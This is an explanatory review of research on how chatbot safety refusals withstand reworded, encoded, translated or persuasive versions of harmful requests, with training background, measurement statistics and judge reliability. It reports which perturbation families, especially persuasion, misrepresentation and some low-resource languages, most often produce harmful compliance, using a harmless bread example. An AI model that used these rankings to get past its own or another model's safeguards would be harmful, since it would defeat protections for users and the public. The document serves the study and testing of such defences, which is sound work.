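# How well chatbot safety refusals withstand changes to the input, compared by type of change

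## What is a refusal, and what counts as changing the input?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud, harassment or weapon-making. A model that refuses a request in plain English may still answer it if someone misspells it, translates it, puts it into a cipher or makes it part of a story. Since about 2023, researchers have been comparing these changes to learn which most often undo a refusal and why.

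### What a refusal looks like

A refusal is a response in which the model has understood a harmful request and gives no usable help with it. Harmful compliance, also called fulfilment, unsafe compliance or attack success in research papers, is a response that does give usable help. Tone does not affect the classification. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 440 harmful requests, counts a reply as fulfilment whenever it contains substantial content that directly serves the request, even if it opens with an apology or carries an ethical warning. A reply that opens with "Sure" but gives no usable help is a refusal.

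Under that rule, a confused reply to a request too scrambled for the model to read counts as a refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) labelled such replies "unclear" in *Jailbroken*, and *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) also counts comprehension failures separately from refusals.

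Most refusals are easy to recognise. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models replied without complying in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%, and a safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. In nine in ten refusals, the model said no outright. It gave an ethical reason in about 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%, and in 39% it also offered safer material in place of what the user wanted.

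Models also refuse requests they should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", a harmless question with an alarming verb.

### How a model learns to refuse

Software cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it. Tokens are numbered chunks that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. "Bread" is probably one token, while "braed" probably splits into two or three. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool for making controlled changes to text, and explains that such changes matter because an edit a person wouldn't notice can still change the token sequence and make it less like anything in the model's training data.

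The model also receives more than the user sees on the screen. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual input as a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies, separated by special marker tokens.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text is toxic, and pre-training does not specifically teach the model to decline requests. Dependable refusals come from what developers do after pre-training.

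In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with the replies they want. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard form. For a request x and a target reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the quantity

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

on average over the training set, where π is the probability the model gives to a token in view of everything before it. The set mixes ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals. In other words, the model imitates. The formula has no term for harm, so a refusal is just one more reply to copy, and what the model picks up at this stage about when to refuse depends on which requests happen to be in the set.

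Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding that a share of about 5% was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data mix of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Two of the safety collections in that mix, CoCoNot and WildJailbreak, supply about 61,000 of its 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, or 3%.

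Next comes preference training, in which people or another model compare replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers do this through reinforcement learning, where the model generates replies and is reinforced for those that score higher, or through direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the compared pairs without a separate scoring model.

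*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. In the ordinary chat version, nearly all of the safety came from supervised fine-tuning, and later training reversed some of that gain. On SORRY-Bench, the pre-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back down only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 9.8%.

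Commercial developers have moved away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5. Its engineers first attach the written safety policy to a request and have a reasoning model consult the policy before answering. A judge model throws out the unsafe answers. The surviving ones become training examples, with the policy text removed from the request, so that the new model learns to reason about the policy without having it in view. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply with

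r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Take some invented numbers. A detailed and dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earns nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2, and a refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives might earn 0.6. OpenAI calls the result safe-completion. When the request is harmful and the reply holds back everything usable, it still counts as a refusal in the sense above. In September 2026 OpenAI was still describing GPT-6 Astra in these terms, by how safely it completed unsafe requests and how well it avoided needless refusals.

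The reason for the change was that the older method had the model judge the user's apparent intent, which depends on phrasing. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical figures about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan.

Kim and Kim trace part of this brittleness to the refusal statements in the training data. In their experiments, these statements made models rely on superficial cues, whereas training on the reasons alone reduced over-refusal and kept safety at a comparable level. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three training methods to three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the model computes a refusal internally. There is therefore little reason to expect refusal to work by the same mechanism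 in every chatbot. None of the methods met all three of their goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

### The model and the filters around it

The model is only one part of a chatbot. Many developers add safety filters, which are separate classifiers that screen inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the safety layers as trained refusals in the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse.

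The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes two products that share one underlying model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. It released Mythos 5 to a small group of approved users with some of those safeguards lifted. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the system sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A refusal seen while testing Fable 5 might therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

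The system prompt can also affect how a model handles harmful requests. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, improved this handling, so results from the website may not match results from the model without those instructions. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, without a filter.

### Changing the form and keeping the request

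Every comparison begins with a seed request, the harmful request in its original plain wording. A perturbation is a change to the seed's form meant to preserve its intent. Wei and colleagues write P for the seed and P′ for the changed version, and ask whether the reply to P′ answers P.

The condition that P′ still asks for the same thing is called intent preservation, and it is easy to break by accident. "How do I bake bread at home?" and "Why do people bake bread at home?" differ by a few words but need quite different answers. If a model refused the harmful counterpart of the "how" question but answered the counterpart of the "why" question, its safety training would not have failed. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, guard against such changes of intent by having a judge (another language model) compare every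 changed request with its seed.

The check is imperfect even on harmless text. Tran had a language model compare texts before and after each change. It judged that layout changes kept the meaning every time and word-level edits did so 74% of the time. Added personas and emotional prefaces scored low because the model reasonably treated them as part of the message. These figures are rough because the test used only six texts. The model also accepted a change from "What is the capital of France" to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", although the two seem to differ in meaning.

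Researchers sort perturbations into families by type. The table applies one change from each family to the bread question.

| Family | What changes | "How do I bake bread at home?" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings and ciphers | A rule replaces the letters, and the reader must undo it | Ipx ep J cblf csfbe bu ipnf? |
| Altered characters and typos | Some letters are wrong, missing or swapped for lookalikes | H0w do I bkae braed at home? |
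| Formatting | The layout or markup changes and the exact words stay | {"question": "How do I bake bread at home?"} |
| Plain paraphrase | Other words carry the same meaning in a neutral tone | What is the way to make a loaf in my own kitchen? |
| Style | The register or genre changes | Yo, what's the move for baking bread at my place? |
| Persuasive or fictional framing | A reason, a role or a story surrounds the request | In my story a baker teaches her nephew to bake bread at home. What does she tell him? |
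| Language | The request moves into another language | Comment faire du pain à la maison ? |

The boundaries between types of change are partly a matter of convention. Xie and colleagues sort 20 changes into four groups (style, persuasion, encoding and language) and count misspellings as style. Tran sorts 68 changes into 11 families. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, group techniques by how they are supposed to work on the model, which gives seven families. Knowing a change's family also doesn't tell you how severe the change is. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) treats the family as the type of stress and grades its severity separately, which is sensible because one typo and a typo in every word are different tests.

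The table leaves out three related problems, each with its own research literature and defences. In a long conversation, a user can spread a harmful purpose over several innocent-looking messages, so that no single message is a changed version of the seed. Machine-optimised strings come from a search program that repeatedly adjusts the input until the model complies, whereas the perturbations above are fixed in advance and people could write most of them by hand. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in documents or web pages that the model processes for a user who may have asked for nothing harmful.

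### Why a change of form might matter

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations in 2023. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, so their results are out of date, but the explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both and aims to test the first one described here.

One way safety training can fail is called mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns ciphers, minor languages and odd file formats from the internet, and can follow instructions written in them. If the safety examples contain no such text, the model may be able to answer a harmful request written that way without having been trained to refuse it.

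The other is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues added harmless-looking instructions that made a refusal awkward to write, and GPT-4 then complied with some requests it would otherwise have refused. When they reversed the instructions, the harmful compliance disappeared on every request in the set, so the effect depended on what the instructions asked for, not just on the presence of extra text.

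They therefore argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Making a model larger does not remove the conflict between its objectives, and it may increase the kinds of text that the model can read but its safety training missed.

These are hypotheses about causes. Wei and colleagues supported them by using them to design new attacks that worked. That shows the hypotheses are useful for prediction, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside a model. The two also overlap, since a request inside a story may both be rare in the safety data and trigger the model's training to be helpful. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for familiar kinds of harmful request that the training examples don't cover well enough. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish poor coverage from no coverage.

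The distinction between mismatched generalisation and competing objectives matters most when fixing a model. Fixing mismatched generalisation requires safety examples in more kinds of text, while fixing competing objectives requires a different reward. OpenAI has tried multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that a reply with a safety score of zero earns nothing however helpful it is. But this reward shapes behaviour only on the requests included in training, and a model can still receive forms of text that training never covered.

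## How can the effect of different changes be measured and compared?

Researchers measure the effect of a change by sending the same harmful requests to the same models in several forms and counting how often each form gets usable help. The result depends on which requests they choose, how they write the changed versions, who labels the replies and how many tries each request gets. A difference in any one of these choices can lead two studies to disagree about the same type of change.

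### From seed requests to a compliance rate

For their August 2026 experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 370 seed requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, after removing duplicates. The requests cover physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing.

Each seed should be a request that a model ought to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two not violations. A model that answers such requests has a high compliance rate even though it has done nothing wrong, and rewording the requests can then undo few refusals.

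The researchers next write one version of each seed request for each type of change, and send the same text to every model. Zhou and colleagues made four versions: a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back; a Chinese translation; English sentences with Chinese noun phrases; and an indirect or hypothetical question. Including the original wording, each request had five forms, for a total of 1,850 prompts per model.

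In some earlier work, researchers asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the requests itself, so a model that was bad at translating could look safe. Writing the versions in advance avoids this problem. Using another chatbot to write them creates a different one, because it may refuse to rephrase the worst requests or may soften them. Zhou and colleagues therefore used translation software and a rule-based program, which never refuse, for three of the four changes. The indirect questions needed a language model, and a judge found that 82.4% of them kept the seed's intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other three changes, so when compliance falls under indirect framing, part of the fall may reflect a milder request.

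The tested versions also represent their whole family of changes only loosely. Zhou and colleagues ran three of their four changes through the same translation software, so a quirk of that software could affect all three. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, several versions add emojis or a question frame to the main change, so the results reflect the combination rather than the altered letters alone.

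Everything except the change being tested should stay fixed, including the system prompt, the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0 and cut replies off at 256 tokens, so they may have missed some harmful content that would have come later in a long answer.

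A judge then labels each reply. For a form f, the compliance rate and the effect of the change are

C(f) = seeds that end in harmful compliance under f ÷ all seeds

Δ(f) = C(f) − C(plain)

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help with 28 of the 370 seeds (7.6%) in plain English and 50 (13.5%) in Chinese. The effect of switching to Chinese is 5.9 percentage points, or a relative rise of 79%. The relative figure sounds much larger, so it helps to check which one a paper gives.

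### Testing the difference seed by seed

A difference of 22 seeds could still be due to chance. Because the same seeds appear in both languages, researchers can check whether each seed's outcome changed.

| GPT-4o-mini, 370 seeds | Harmful compliance in Chinese | No harmful compliance in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance in English | 26 | 2 |
| No harmful compliance in English | 24 | 318 |

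The seeds with the same outcome in both languages don't show which language is worse. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the seeds whose outcome changed, of which 24 became unsafe and 2 became safe. If translation made no difference, each of these 26 seeds would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a fair coin. The probability of two or fewer heads in 26 tosses is

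(1 + 26 + 325) ÷ 2²⁶ = 352 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.000005

The three numbers in the bracket are how many ways there are to get zero, one and two heads. Doubling the result, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.00001, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the language had no effect.

Accounting for the pairing changes the p-value a good deal. An unpaired test, which treats the 28 and the 50 as results from two unrelated groups, gives a p-value of about 0.009 because it doesn't account for the fact that nearly all the seeds that failed in English also failed in Chinese.

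Zhou and colleagues made 20 such comparisons, testing four changes on each of five models. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 20 tests of changes with no effect would produce one false positive on average. They corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. Even when multiplied by 20, the p-value for the Chinese result is about 0.0002, well below the threshold. The unpaired p-value of 0.009 would have become about 0.17, which is above it.

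Most of the 20 comparisons were not statistically significant after Holm's correction, but that doesn't show that those changes to the input had no effect. In a typical comparison, only 26 seeds changed outcome, and at least 21 of them had to change in the same direction to pass the strictest step of Holm's method (a difference of 4.3 points). Zhou and colleagues estimate that their tests had about an 80% chance or better of detecting an effect only when some 78% or more of the changed outcomes went in the same direction. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects.

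### Replies that are neither refusal nor compliance

So far each reply has counted as harmful compliance or not. This is too crude for changes that make a request hard to read.

Suppose a small model gives harmful help with 20 of 100 plain requests and refuses the other 80. When researchers encode the requests, the model misunderstands 80, complies with 5 and refuses 15. A yes-or-no score that counts misunderstandings as refusals would rise from 80 refusals to 95, even though the model complied with 25% of the requests it understood (5 of 20), slightly more than the 20% before. The model seems safer only because it misunderstood most of the encoded requests, and a more capable version might lose this apparent safety.

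*Quad-State Safety Evaluation* counts comprehension failures separately. Of 343 replies that were harmful when the request was in plain English, 299 became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses when the request was encoded. The study labels empty or garbled replies "indeterminate".

The compliance rate among understood requests can be misleading, because the requests a model decodes may be shorter or simpler than the rest. Reporting all outcomes as shares of the full set of requests is safer.

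It can also be hard to tell a refusal from a comprehension failure. "I can't help with that" may come from a model that has decoded the request, or from one that has noticed a single alarming word. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* counts short refusals as safe responses, and its judge and human annotator disagreed most often over whether a response was safe or a comprehension failure. The judge chose comprehension failure more often than the annotator did, so the study may overstate how often it occurs. The study did not test harmless requests in the same encoding, which would help separate the two outcomes. If a model can't read an encoded question about baking bread, its refusal of an encoded harmful request is little evidence about its safety training.

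### How far to trust the judge

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is keyword matching, which checks the reply against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If the reply contains none of them, the attack counts as a success.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attack methods on three open-weight models with 50 requests. One method translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and kept the highest-scoring reply. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of the eight, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model judged the replies for refusal, detail and persuasiveness. The researchers then read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back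 into English. Keyword matching had counted these comprehension failures as harmful compliance.

To check a judge, researchers have people label some of the same replies. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because most replies in a typical test are refusals and a judge that always answered "refusal" would agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

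Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, judge the same 250 replies, and the models agreed on 95.2% of them. One labeled 21 replies unsafe and the other 19. If they had assigned those numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed about 85.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.952 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or 0.67.

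The largest early check of automated judges was in SORRY-Bench. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 replies by hand, half of them to plain requests and half to changed ones, then used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the rest to test them. Keyword matching scored 37.3 on a kappa scale, where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels. GPT-4o scored 78.9 without extra training, and smaller chat models trained on the human labels scored between 80.8 and 83.8. A trained model with 7 billion parameters could judge all the replies in about 10 seconds, while GPT-4o took more than four minutes. Some judges without the extra training did badly because their safety training made them refuse to assess the harmful text.

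Newer judges perform about as well without special training. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two of them with three human annotators on 80 samples, and the judges agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

| Judge | Source | Human labels used for the check | κ × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Xie and colleagues | 4,400 replies | 37 |
| GPT-4o | Xie and colleagues | 4,400 replies | 79 |
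| Chat models trained on human labels | Xie and colleagues | 4,400 replies | 81–84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Zhou and colleagues | 185 replies, one annotator | 86 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a rule for short refusals | *Quad-State Safety Evaluation* | 100 replies, one annotator | 85 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3 | *Chain of Risk* | 80 samples, three annotators | 74 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each study used different replies and a different definition of harm. Agreement can also vary within a study. Zhou and colleagues' judge scored 0.92 on English replies, 0.82 on Chinese replies and 0.81 on replies to mixed-language requests. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), agreement between two recent judges ranged from 0.58 on Qwen's replies to 0.81 on Llama's. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found agreement of 0.47 to 0.66 among three automated safety judges, although the broad trends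 were similar across judges.

Uneven errors matter more than the average error rate when researchers compare families. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If a judge catches a share t of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share w of the harmless ones, and the true compliance rate is c, then on average

reported rate = t × c + w × (1 − c)

Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests in both plain and encoded form, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful replies. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies to plain requests, the reported compliance rate for those requests is 10.8%. If it wrongly flags 20% of harmless replies to encoded requests because they look strange, the reported rate is 27%. Encoding then seems to raise compliance by 16 points when it has no effect. This can happen even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from Chouldechova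 and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence on judges. It used 6,642 human labels to test four specialised safety judges. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

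These figures are consistent with the high kappas above, because the researchers kept only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22% (the paper seems to have swapped the harmful and harmless percentages). The four judges are also older and more specialised than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Nemotron 3 Ultra. Still, a reported compliance rate counts only flagged replies, so it depends on how accurately judges rate replies like these.

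*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that randomly changed letters and retried up to 10,000 times from the highest success rate to the lowest. Each retry had given the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply by mistake. The correction removes these false alarms but can't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had marked safe. When comparing families of changes, the best safeguard is to have people label a sample of replies from each family.

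### Several forms and several tries

A compliance rate covers one form at a time, while the union rate is the share of seeds that led to harmful compliance in at least one tested form. For GPT-4o-mini, the union rate was 16.8%, or 62 seeds. Chinese, its worst single form, accounted for 50 of them, and the other 12 led to harmful compliance only in other forms.

The union rate can only stay the same or rise as researchers add forms, so a rate over 20 forms isn't comparable with a rate over 5. Judging errors also accumulate across forms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of replies in each of five forms, and the errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will have a union rate of nearly 10%.

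Random variation in the model's replies could inflate the union in the same way. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues sent the plain wording five times to two of the models they tested, at temperature 0, and counted the seeds that became unsafe on a repeat. This count is the noise floor, the amount of apparent change when the request stays the same. None of the 370 seeds became unsafe for either model, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies had different wording.

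Other models may be less steady. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different random seeds and found that 5% to 12% of them changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, and 12% to 24% at temperature 1. The judge accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model at temperature 0. A noise floor of zero therefore applies only to particular models and settings, so each study needs to measure its own.

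Chatbots normally run above temperature 0, so a user who gets a refusal can ask again and may get a different answer. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses 98% of the time (p = 2%) and attempts are independent, a user who asks 50 times (k = 50) has about a 64% chance of getting harmful help at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

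The tries may not be independent in this sense, mainly because requests differ. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request succeeds 2% of the time, or that one request in ten succeeds 20% of the time and the others never do. In the second case, nearly all of that tenth would succeed at least once in 50 tries, so the total would be about 10% instead of 64%. Whenever p varies between requests, putting the average into the formula overestimates the total.

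*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β has an average of α ÷ (α + β). With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average is again 2%, but most requests have a probability close to zero and a few have a much higher one. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries at a randomly chosen request is about 22%.

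Changing the form between tries doesn't make them independent either. If GPT-4o-mini's results on the five forms had been independent, its separate compliance rates imply that it would have complied with about 37% of seeds in at least one form. It actually complied with 16.8%, because it tends to comply with the same seeds in several forms. The formula also doesn't hold when a person or program uses each refusal to choose the next wording, since p then changes from one try to the next.

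*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a success only if all k tries succeed. If each try independently has a 90% chance of success, at least one success in ten tries is practically certain, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. Counting any success is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one answer, while requiring every try to succeed shows whether a change works reliably.

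Giving each type of change the same number of tries matters most when comparing them. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published result in which one method scored 89% and a rival that used machine-optimised strings scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

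To measure the effect of a change, the unchanged request should be tried as many times as the changed one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 at its usual temperature. With one try each, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to their language-model judge, and about 42% did according to one researcher's informal reading. An attack that reached 50% on this model after 100 tries would therefore have done no better than repeating the unchanged request.

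### Small samples and inconsistent set-ups

Even with a good judge and equal tries, many published comparisons are too small to distinguish families of changes with similar effects. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a smaller selection, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they chose it. If a model complies with 75 of 150 requests, the compliance rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving that interval takes about four times as many requests. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were drawn from a larger pool of similar ones, and real users may ask quite different things.

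Technical details that papers often leave out can affect results as much as the change under study. One is the chat template, the exact arrangement of marker tokens around the system prompt and the messages. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack with machine-optimised strings against Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, and on 85% with the default template in a popular software library. Storing the model's parameters at lower precision, which saves memory, reduced the rate from 77% to 71%. Leaving out the system message reduced it to 47%.

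That last result is not a general rule. Xie and colleagues found that omitting the marker tokens altogether raised harmful compliance in Llama 2 and Gemma by 7 to 30 points but had little effect on Llama 3. Whether harmful compliance rises or falls depends on the model and on which part is missing, so researchers can't correct for a different set-up afterwards by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

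Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) studied such interactions directly in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They sent 520 requests to seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and switched three parts of the input on and off: a system prompt (usually one asking for caution), a sentence telling the model how to open its answer, and an attack. One attack was Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters, digits and symbols.

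Removing the system prompt raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with encoded requests from 1.5% to 6.5%, and the change was statistically significant in four of the six models with usable data. The opening sentence had a far larger effect. One version of a model called Zephyr complied with 96% of encoded requests when the sentence was included and with none when it was left out. Whether encoding looked highly effective at getting past this model's refusals or harmless would therefore depend on whether a study included the sentence. With both the system prompt and the opening sentence present, encoding raised this version's compliance from 80% to 96% but lowered compliance from 20% to 12% in a version of Zephyr with further preference training.

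The study's judge rated replies only from safe to unsafe, so the zero could mean that the model refused or that it couldn't decode the request. The study also tested significance with the Mann-Whitney test, which is meant for two separate groups. Both conditions used the same 520 requests, so a paired test would have been a better fit.

Significance tests are rare in this field. Machado and colleagues looked at 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that four used statistical methods to analyse their results more deeply. Only two of the 40 (5%) used these methods to study variation in success rates, while the other two used them for something else.

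Beyer and colleagues also argue for small tests, because some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations for each request, larger test sets would shut out researchers with modest budgets, and 50 requests are enough to show a very large effect. But 50 requests are too few to rank families that are close together. With 50 seeds, the smallest difference that gives a p-value below 0.05 in McNemar's test is 12 percentage points, which is six seeds changing outcome, all in the same direction. At the strictest step of a correction for 20 comparisons, the minimum rises to ten seeds, or 20 points.

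## Which changes defeat refusals most often in side-by-side tests?

In the two broadest side-by-side tests, persuasion raised compliance far more than any other type of change. Changes in writing style had a smaller effect, encodings usually lowered compliance, and translation raised it in some models and lowered it in others. Both tests used the same 20 changes, the first on eight models in 2024 and the second on mostly newer models in 2026.

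### The 2024 results

SORRY-Bench has ten requests on each of 44 topics, all written as plain commands. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the requests in six writing styles and with five persuasion techniques. They also used Google Translate to translate the requests into five languages and a program to convert them into four codes, such as Morse code. Each model gave one reply to each version. The researchers decoded or translated the replies into English, and a judge model checked whether they fulfilled the original request.

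The table shows the percentage of plain requests each model complied with, and by how many percentage points each family of changes shifted that rate on average. The averages come from the published results for the individual changes. The low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for models to train on, are Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi.

| Model | Plain requests | Writing style | Persuasion | Encoding | Low-resource languages | Chinese and French |
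|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +10 | +60 | −6 | −1 | +2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | +5 | +52 | −15 | +21 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +4 | +31 | −21 | +33 | +6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +6 | +36 | −34 | +27 | +6 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +3 | +60 | −18 | +57 | +11 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | +3 | +36 | −33 | −23 | +11 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +4 | +16 | −67 | −45 | +5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +6 | +14 | −68 | −39 | −2 |
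| Average | 36 | +5 | +38 | −33 | +4 | +6 |

The five persuasion techniques were logical argument, evidence, endorsement by an authority, endorsement by an expert, and misrepresentation, in which the user describes themselves or the situation falsely. Compliance rose by 5 to 67 points in 39 of the 40 pairings of a technique with a model. The exception was evidence with OpenChat, which made no difference. Misrepresentation had the largest average effect, at about 45 points, and evidence had the smallest, at 27.

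Even appeals to evidence raised compliance by twice as much on average as technical wording, the most effective writing style. Technical wording was the only style that raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Role play was less consistent, adding 19 to 30 points in Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat but no more than 8 in any other model.

Phrasing the request as a question lowered compliance by 1 to 13 points in six models and raised it by 2 points in the other two. Two points is about nine of the 440 requests. The smallest of these differences could be chance, because Xie and colleagues generally ran the models at temperature 0.7, where some replies would change on a second try.

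How much a change raises a model's compliance rate depends partly on how often the model already complied with plain requests. Mistral complied with 67% of them, so no change could add more than 33 points. Persuasion added 16, about half of the possible rise. It added 31 points to Llama 3 8B's rate, but that was only 39% of the possible rise. Llama therefore looks easier to persuade if the rise is measured in points, but Mistral does if it is measured as a share of the plain requests each model refused.

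Encodings ran into the opposite limit, zero compliance. OpenChat's fall of 68 points and Gemma's fall of 18 both took compliance to about zero, so the drops in the encoding column are about as large as the models' compliance rates on the plain requests. Most models failed to follow the encoded requests and often replied with nonsense, so OpenChat's drop is not evidence that encoding made it safer. GPT-4o's compliance rose by 12 and 16 points with two of the codes, possibly because it could follow instructions in them, and fell by 20 and 30 points with the other two.

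Low-resource languages raised compliance by an average of 4 points across eight models, but that average isn't representative of any single model. Gemma's compliance rose by 57 points and Mistral's fell by 45, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Chinese and French had smaller, more consistent effects, raising compliance in every model except OpenChat.

### The same changes on newer models

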